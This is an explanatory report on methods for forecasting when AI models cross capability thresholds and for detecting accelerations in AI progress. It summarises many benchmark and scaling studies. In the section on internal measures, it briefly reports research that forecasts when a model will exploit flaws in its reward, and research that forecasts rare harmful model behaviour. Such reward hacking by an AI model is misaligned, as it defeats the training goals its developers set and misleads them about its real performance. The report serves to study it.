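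To check the result, Kalyan and colleagues counted the arrows between school years. As expected, far more ran from earlier years to later ones than the reverse. A small fraction ran backwards, including one from an English skill to a science skill taught a year earlier. The researchers attribute these errors to relying on a language model's judgment.

This check can find only some of the mistakes. An arrow from a first-year skill to a third-year skill points in the right direction even if the two skills are unrelated. The skill descriptions also included the school year, which the model may have used to guess the direction. A stricter check would hide the year, add pairs that experts consider unrelated, and count how often the model connects those pairs.

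Kalyan and colleagues use the map mainly to interpret how a small model learns and forgets, where an occasional wrong arrow does limited harm. Wrong arrows would matter more in a search for canaries. If the language model tends to draw too many arrows from broad skills such as "understands instructions", those skills will look like canaries even if few other skills depend on them.

### How maps go wrong

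Leaving a route off the map is perhaps the most serious error, because a step is a bottleneck only if there is no other way to reach the later milestone. For example, an analyst who had made a redesigned model a prerequisite for the Word in Context test would have been watching for the wrong event, since PaLM beat chance on the test without one. It helps to ask experts for a second way to reach each important milestone, especially one they consider wasteful or inelegant.

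A map can also wrongly assume that models learn skills in the same order as people. School curricula reflect what children can learn at a certain age, but a language model is trained on elementary and university textbooks in the same training run. Jin and colleagues' odd result for mathematics may come from a flaw in their method, or the models may learn in a different order from children. Only a training experiment could distinguish these explanations, and until someone runs one, an arrow taken from a curriculum should count as a guess.

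Maps also go out of date. Cremer and Whittlestone expect poorly understood milestones to break up into smaller ones, and new arrows between them could turn an ordinary node into a canary. Maps inferred from scores can become outdated within a year or two. Jin and colleagues found that the pattern of scores among models uploaded in 2024 and 2025 differed sharply from the pattern among those uploaded in 2022 and 2023. Krakauer found that the link between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, after removing the general factor, fell from 0.92 in the year to March 2024 to 0.13 in the following six months. Each period had no more than eight models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

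Despite these problems, Cremer and Whittlestone argue that an imperfect map is better than each researcher's private guesses. They would rather watch a few false canaries than miss a real one, so they suggest a low bar for what counts as a canary. They also warn that publishing a good map may show developers what to work on next.

### Scoring a map against later events

Cremer and Whittlestone say that only trying their method and tracking its predictions would show how accurate it is. To make those predictions checkable, each node needs a test and a pass mark, which their own canaries lacked. Each arrow also needs a precise meaning. If an arrow from A to B means that A is necessary for B, one model that passes B and fails A refutes it, provided the tests are reliable. If it means only that A helps with B, the analyst has to predict how much sooner or more often B will follow.

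Getting the order of milestones right is weak evidence that a map is correct, because arrows drawn at random from easier to harder milestones would also get most of the order right. The analyst should compare the map with a simple forecast that uses only a capability index and the difficulty of each test. For an arrow from A to B, the most useful cases are pairs of models with similar index scores where only one has passed A. If the arrow is right, that model or its successors should pass B more often.

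Suppose a map has 20 arrows, and for each arrow from A to B the analyst gives a 70% chance that a developer whose model passes A will have one that passes B within a year. The simple forecast gives 40%. The analyst can compare the two with a Brier score, here the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is again better. If 14 of the 20 predictions come true, the map scores 0.21 and the simple forecast 0.30. If only eight come true, the map scores 0.33 and the simple forecast 0.24, so the analyst would have done better without the map. Twenty arrows are a small sample, and the sample is effectively smaller if many start from the same node, since one mistake about that node could spoil all of their forecasts.

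The analyst should also record the lead time, which is how long B took to follow A. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress. They suggest adding timescales to the map so that people can choose canaries that leave enough time to prepare.

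## Predicting when a model will cross a threshold

A map of dependencies can show which capability to watch, but not when models will gain it. Extrapolating from past scores doesn't help while every model still scores zero, so researchers have tried four other approaches: fine-tuning weaker models on the task, sampling enough answers to catch rare successes, predicting the score from other benchmarks, and measuring changes inside the network.

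### Fine-tuning weaker models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that extra training on similar questions lowers the threshold on MMLU. Snell and colleagues turned this effect into a forecast. They wanted to predict the loss at which a model starts to beat chance when it sees only a few solved examples in its instructions. Like Du and colleagues, they place the threshold at a level of loss, E, and they assume that the score rises in a straight line as loss falls below it:

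score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score below the threshold and A is the slope. Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, so weaker models, which have higher loss, begin to succeed. After D examples, the threshold is:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The analyst needs training examples for the task and copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. They fine-tune each copy on samples of different sizes, down to a few hundred examples, and fit all the constants jointly to the scores. Setting D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

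Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the real one. They then left out the most capable small versions to see how early the forecast would still have worked.

| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute | The same lead in time |
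|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 19 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 18 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 11 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 8 months |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every nine months. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate, which dates from 2022. Better algorithms would shorten these leads, because models would reach the same loss with less compute.

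Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would cross the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The loss at the predicted threshold was only about 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's, so an error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would greatly change the predicted model size.

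The forecasts did not become steadily less reliable as the lead grew. On GSM8K, one narrowly failed, while others with a shorter and a longer lead succeeded. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, because agents must combine many skills, and that the formula may not transfer to models with a different architecture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still put the method's reach at four times the compute. By comparison, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models with a thousandth of the compute, but only for abilities that the smaller models already had.

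### Counting rare successes

A model that fails all 100 questions on a test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a way to measure such low success rates. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, usually once or twice. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues stopped at 100,000 attempts if the model had not yet succeeded r times.

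To forecast a larger model's success rate, they derived a formula from the way loss falls with size:

P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. If the formula holds, plotting log(−log P) against log N gives a straight line, which the analyst can extend.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would perform. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. Other forecasts were less accurate, such as the one for naming films from emoji, where they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale, since the largest model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

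Suppose an analyst tests a 100-million-parameter model on one programming problem until it succeeds twice, and the second success comes on attempt 40,000. The estimated success rate is r/K, where r is the number of successes and K is the number of attempts, which gives one in 20,000. When successes are rare and r is 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24/K to 5.57/K, or from one in 165,000 to one in 7,200. (These multipliers are half the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a chi-squared distribution with 2r degrees of freedom.) Waiting for ten successes would take about 200,000 attempts but narrow the interval to between one in 42,000 and one in 12,000. The estimate r/K is also biased upwards, averaging about twice the true rate when r is 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias.

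Suppose a 400-million-parameter model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the analyst has measured this rate precisely. Extending the line through the two estimates gives a success rate of about 10% for a 26-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model's true rate is at the bottom of its interval, the forecast rises to 27%, because the improvement between the two models was steeper. If its true rate is at the top, the forecast falls to 4%. Even this wide range is useful, because both small models would probably have scored zero on an ordinary 100-question test.

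PassUntil works only on tasks whose answers a computer can check and a model is very unlikely to guess, which rules out multiple-choice questions.

The formula also fails on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, improvement accelerated as the models grew, so a straight line would have predicted too little progress. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge.

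Hu and colleagues proved that a need for several reasoning steps would not explain this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits performance, so growth slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model may have two mechanisms for the same task, one that works better at first and another that improves faster with size and eventually takes over. Two-mechanism curves fitted the results, though they call their own check of the explanation superficial. If they are right, results from smaller models could describe a mechanism that larger models no longer rely on.

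Barez and colleagues describe a related 2025 method by Jones and colleagues for forecasting rare harmful behaviour. It finds the queries in a small sample that are most likely to trigger the behaviour and uses them to predict the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries. The method forecasts what a model may do once many people use it, rather than what a larger model will be able to do.

### Predicting from other benchmarks

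The strong correlations between benchmarks make it hard to tell which skills depend on which, but they help with forecasting. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 public models from 21 families and reduced them to three general factors. These accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The analyst fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a new task from the factors:

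score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's factor scores, and the other letters are constants. Within each model family, the factors rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so using the factors lets the analyst put all the families on one curve.

Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the forecasts were accurate and much better than forecasts based on compute. They also published their formulas before seeing later models, and the forecasts remained accurate for 20 models released by September 2024. But the method needs some models that score slightly above chance. Its test on AI agents was also very small, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude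 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

The method also doesn't provide a date, because it starts from a model's scores on other benchmarks, and for a future model the analyst has to predict those too. Pimpale and colleagues did this by extending the first factor over time and then converting it into a benchmark score. In tests on past data from 38 models, the typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 when they predicted scores directly from compute. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead. Longer forecasts were very uncertain. They expected agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

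Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute, then checked whether this boundary held for newer models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These checks covered only the following three months, but the boundaries also mostly held for models released up to March 2026.

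The main exception was competition mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary rose from 3% to 94% between 2022 and 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. An analyst who relied on an early curve for mathematics would have missed almost all of the improvement.

### Measuring changes inside the network

A network can also develop the internal mechanism for a skill before it shows the skill. The clearest example is delayed generalisation, often called grokking. A small network trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, soon memorises the sums in its training data. It fails on new sums for a long time, then suddenly gets them right.

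Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found the cause of the network's sudden improvement. They worked out that the trained network added numbers using trigonometric identities. They defined a progress measure, a number that tracks how much of this mechanism exists, and calculated it for copies of the network saved during training. The mechanism had grown gradually while scores on new sums were flat. Scores rose suddenly as the mechanism neared completion, and training then removed the memorised answers.

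Researchers have since found similar sequences in language models. In a 2024 study, attention patterns that follow sentence structure appeared before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing them delayed the improvement. In 2025, Zucchet and colleagues found that components for recalling facts formed during a plateau in the model's factual knowledge, shortly before that knowledge grew rapidly. Such warnings last for only part of one training run. That may be enough time for a developer to pause and investigate, but it doesn't help outsiders who lack access to the saved copies of the model.

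It is also hard to know in advance what to measure. Nanda and colleagues needed the fully trained network to define their measure. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) avoid this by grouping training examples whose losses change together, which can reveal an abruptly learned concept even when nobody knows the mechanism. But internal changes may be gradual even when behaviour changes suddenly. In one controlled experiment, many components improved slowly and their combined effect produced the jump in behaviour, so looking for a sudden change in any one component would have failed.

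Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually start from a known transition and look back for signs of it. This method can't measure the false alarm rate because it leaves out internal changes that led to nothing. One 2026 study came closer to a real forecast. It used signals from reinforcement learning, such as how far the model had drifted from its starting behaviour, to predict whether the model would later exploit flaws in its reward. Given one case where this happened and one where it didn't, the forecast would rank the first as more likely 82% of the time. This is useful evidence about a known failure, but it doesn't show that anyone can foresee an unfamiliar capability.

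### How often forecasts from loss fail

Forecasts that go from compute to loss and then to a task score rely on a stable relationship between loss and the score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked this relationship on 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were noisy.

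Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They therefore counted S-shaped curves as failures, although Ruan and colleagues' method can fit them. Other methods might predict more than 39% of tasks, but an analyst still shouldn't assume a smooth trend without checking.

Scores on the same task can also follow different trends in different experiments. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer options and a different test set-up. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

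Keeping the training data fixed seems to remove much of this problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss then corresponds to capability even when the model's architecture changes. When a developer changes the data, the analyst should fit the curve again.

### Gains that pre-training curves leave out

A model can also cross a threshold without more pre-training. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and instructions, and it solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. A curve based on pre-training compute would predict the same score for both systems.

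*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, if each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 percentage points to a score and a new tool adds 7, the tool raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about five.

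Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published results. They could often give only a minimum for the gain, for example when a small model with tools beat a much larger one without them.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | No change |
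| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Using a trained checker to choose from 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Learning to follow instructions from human examples and ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | No change |

These techniques date from 2023 or earlier, and good models now use most of them routinely. But improvements of this size could eliminate a forecast's lead time. The furthest forecast by Snell and colleagues reached 4.3 times the compute, while most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied were equivalent to more than five times the compute. If a threshold requires four times the current compute, and compute doubles every nine months, models will reach it in 18 months. An improvement equivalent to doubling the compute on that task would halve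 the wait, and one equivalent to a fivefold increase would remove it.

The gain applies only to the task used to measure it, as the last row of the table shows. It can also change with the size of the model, and two improvements together may produce a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. If no model has an ability yet, there may be no curve from which to estimate C′. The analyst then has to use a figure from a similar task, which makes the forecast much less certain.

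Analysts can forecast some of these gains once they know the technique. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much step-by-step reasoning would help stronger ones. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pre-training loss strongly determines a model's reference score, but the rate of improvement with further training is noticeably harder to predict. Analysts should therefore repeat the forecast with the best available tools and later training, and again whenever a new technique appears. Even then, a technique not yet invented can lead a model to cross the threshold earlier than forecast.

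## Testing a record of progress for a change of pace

Because these forecasts can miss a new technique, analysts also need to notice when progress has already sped up. They usually plot capability against release date and look for a bend. This requires several years of data on one scale, but most benchmarks saturate too soon to provide it.

### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, builds a longer record by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

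score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when its questions are similarly hard. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. With the same slope and a difficulty of 3.5, the scores are 0.3% and 7%. The same gain in capability can therefore raise scores a lot on one benchmark and only slightly on another, so a sudden rise on a single benchmark is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

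The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so many solutions fit equally well, and the researchers fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The published ECI uses the same method with rescaled units.

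### Fitting a line with a bend

To look for a change of pace, the researchers fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the leading models:

C(t) = a + b₁t before the date T

C(t) = a + b₁T + b₂(t − T) after it

The fit estimates T along with the two slopes. The test reports an acceleration if b₂/b₁ exceeds a chosen threshold, here 2. Anthropic also calculates slope ratios from its own index.

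Nobody knows the true dates of past accelerations, so the researchers tried the test on simulated data. In one set-up, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all the models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long on average, while the size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

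But on average, the test also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. The researchers recommend the test only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right, especially if real accelerations are rare.

In the real record, the pace changed in spring 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. The test would not have raised an alarm, because its threshold was a doubling of the rate. The analyst should report the ratio as well as the verdict, so that readers can tell a near miss from a clear negative. Growth in METR's time horizons also seemed to speed up in 2024, from doubling every seven months to every four. This supports the finding, though the two records include many of the same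 models and so aren't independent.

### Comparing eight curves on four records

Progress can follow shapes other than a line with one bend. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
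|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two lines | Can jump and change slope |
| Line with at most one bend | One or two joined lines | Can change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises at a rate set by p |
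| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured the prediction error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. It also dropped individual models, or blocks of the record, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

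On the first three measures, the single line predicted worse than accelerating curves. The best fit overall was the pair of separate lines, in which reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the pace is now constant or still rising, which is the most important question about a cascade.

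The separate lines also rely on hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have sorted models into these two groups, because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out that September. But the separate lines may help explain why the earlier test put its bend several months before reasoning models appeared. The two lines in that test had to meet, so they couldn't show a sudden jump, and the best fit may have started climbing too early to compensate.

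WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. This may be because its record is short, or because it gives models only five attempts at each problem and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to other areas.

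### A sharper break in choosing experiments

The most dramatic break so far is in a narrower skill, designing experiments and learning from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight machine-learning problems. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

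Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with the expert directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn measured them against other models and converted the results.

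They then tried a break at the release date of every leading model that had at least three others on each side. For each date, they fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after, and calculated how much the fit improved. It improved most with a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later figure. To check for a false alarm, they ran the same search on 3,000 artificial records with no break. Fewer than one in 1,000 produced a break as strong.

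The date of the break is less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of cases, and at a nearby release in most of the others. The pace before the break is also uncertain because only six models came before it. The confidence interval for the doubling time in that period runs from 6.6 to 54 months.

A second measure from the same runs, the performance multiplier, had no significant break. It compares final scores and ignores how long the runs took to reach them. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

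Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier grew to 2.7 times its earlier value, from 0.84 to 2.30. When scores improve slowly late in a run, a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Both measures are legitimate, but the compute multiplier would make a smooth improvement look much faster near the expert's level. A laboratory short of computing time would care about the hours saved, even if the final results were only a little better.

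Jaffe and Sherburn also replaced release dates with ECI scores. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 afterwards, so faster general progress does not fully explain the break. This pattern is closer to what we would expect from a cascade, where a modest general gain brings a large gain in one skill. But the test uses the same multiplier, so it could have the same distortion. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and all the tasks had quick, reliable scoring. The break is therefore good evidence that models became more efficient at well-defined experiments, but much weaker evidence about original research.

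### Will the faster pace level off?

An analyst can't tell from a bend alone how long a faster pace will last. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's record could come from technologies that each follow an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

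A curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. If that point came in spring or early summer 2025, when the leading models had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours on METR's original tasks, the ceiling would be about three to four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was higher, at 4 hours 49 minutes, although its confidence interval was wide enough to include the ceiling.

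Their more elaborate model combines two S-curves:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here h is the time horizon, "base" is the capability of a model that does not reason before answering, and "reasoning" is the capability added by training it to reason. The γs are constants. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the same data could support a plateau. They did not present the forecast as rigorous, and acknowledged that they had judged the fit on the data used to make it.

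Later results count against the predicted plateau. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 173 minutes in November 2025, and extending that at METR's original doubling time gives about six and a half hours in early July 2026. Each of the two S-curves can at most double after its inflection point, so even the most generous reading of the forecast allows only a fourfold rise, to about 26 hours. Faisal reported that by November 2026 models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The newer tasks differ from the ones Ge and colleagues used, so the comparison is rough, but the mismatch would have to be large for the forecast to hold.

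The claim that base capability had levelled off also looks wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measured how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do without writing out any reasoning. The best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. The same project had earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was close to the top of the test, so the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes would be ahead of the forecast.

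The general idea of successive S-curves is harder to reject. Ge and colleagues proved that if k equally steep S-curves multiply together, with inflection points α apart, the product at time x is roughly:

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

Its growth rate is therefore about k − x/α, which falls by one each time another curve passes its inflection point. Doubling times should therefore lengthen well before the final plateau. METR's have instead become shorter, at 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Ge and colleagues recognise that a new technology can start another curve and speed growth up again, so almost any record could fit the idea if developers keep finding new methods. The idea is still a useful warning that a break caused by one new method may fade as developers exhaust that method.

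### Counting discoveries

All these measures depend on purpose-written tests. A separate check is to count what people and AI systems have discovered, as METR did in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). METR looked for changes in the pace of progress in three fields, whether or not anyone credited AI.

The clearest rise was in reports of security flaws in software. The table compares the pace in 2026 with that in 2025, assuming the same rate for the rest of 2026.

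| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The number of more severe flaws generally increased less. The security company VulnCheck found that the total number of reported flaws rose 45% from one half-year to the next, while the number that attackers had exploited rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attacks can come months or years after a report. METR also points out that people may be spending far more on looking for flaws, in which case a higher count reflects a larger effort as well as better models.

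METR judged in August that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated, but that the baseline was poor. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and the website that tracks them often records when someone noticed a solution, which can be long after the solution appeared. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. In METR's reconstructed record, the pace increases in 2024, when AI was not yet an obvious explanation.

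By December the rise was too large for such difficulties to matter much. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year and the most in any year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on 20 November. A break this large is clear without a statistical test. Any repeat of the count should rank the problems using papers from before the solutions, since papers may mention a problem more often once it is solved.

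Counts like these rarely include the failures. One exception is OpenAI's October release of 372 mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9%. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the results did not come from searching for them. If OpenAI or others publish the number of attempts again, analysts can compare success rates on similarly hard problems to tell whether an increase in results came from better models or more attempts.

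The third field, algorithmic efficiency, shows how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. METR examined seven records in August and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year. The matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, had fallen by only 0.0024 in six improvements since 2010, to about 2.3713. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined.

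The number of operations needed to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, fell in two steps. A method OpenAI published in October reduced it from n log n to n(log n)^0.9999999999999, where n is the length of the signal. For a million data points, ignoring constant factors, this saves much less than one operation. In November, OpenAI proved that the lowest possible number in the standard model is about n√(log n), which for the same million points cuts 20 million operations to about 4.5 million. A count of discoveries would give the two results equal weight, and neither would show up in a record of speeds in practical use.

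In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. That would be a cascade among discoveries. An analyst couldn't detect it by counting papers and would have to check which later results depend on the new ideas.

### Pitfalls in reading the record

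Testing many dates for a break raises the chance of finding one that isn't real. If an analyst tests ten dates with a 5% false alarm rate for each, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Jaffe and Sherburn address this by repeating the whole search on records with no break. Another remedy is to choose the date in advance. METR's study of discoveries highlighted January 2026, but it did so in August of that year, so the fixed date helps only if the choice didn't depend on the data.

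Most tests use only models that set a record when released, and there may be just a handful of these after the suspected break. Suppose five models come out at even intervals over three months, and each capability score has a typical error of 0.05 units. The standard error of their slope is then about 0.25 units a year, almost half the normal pace of 0.55. It falls to 0.10 with ten models over six months. Waiting the extra three months makes the estimate much more reliable but shortens the lead time.

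Errors in scores can also change which models count as record-setters, because a model can make or miss the list by luck. A METR staff note warns against caring whether a model is just below the previous best or 10 or 20% above it.

Saturated tests can hide progress. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, raising capability from 3.5 to 4.0 raises the score only from 98.9% to 99.8%. Almost a year of progress then adds less than one percentage point, which a few errors in the answer key could hide. A test can also have too few questions at the level that matters. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that set the trend in 2025, and that their topics were public, so a developer could improve its result by training on similar tasks, even by accident.

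Release dates can distort a record of progress, because a company can publish a model or a batch of proofs months after producing it. OpenAI released its 372 results on a single day, so a daily count would show a large spike that reflects the company's schedule. Microsoft reports security flaws in monthly batches, dated by when it fixes and discloses them. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models and reading off a value for every day, so that months with many releases got no extra weight, and its conclusions didn't change.

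Sometimes the measure changes along with the models. When METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed. An analyst who combined old scores for older models with new scores for newer ones could have mistaken part of this revision for an acceleration.

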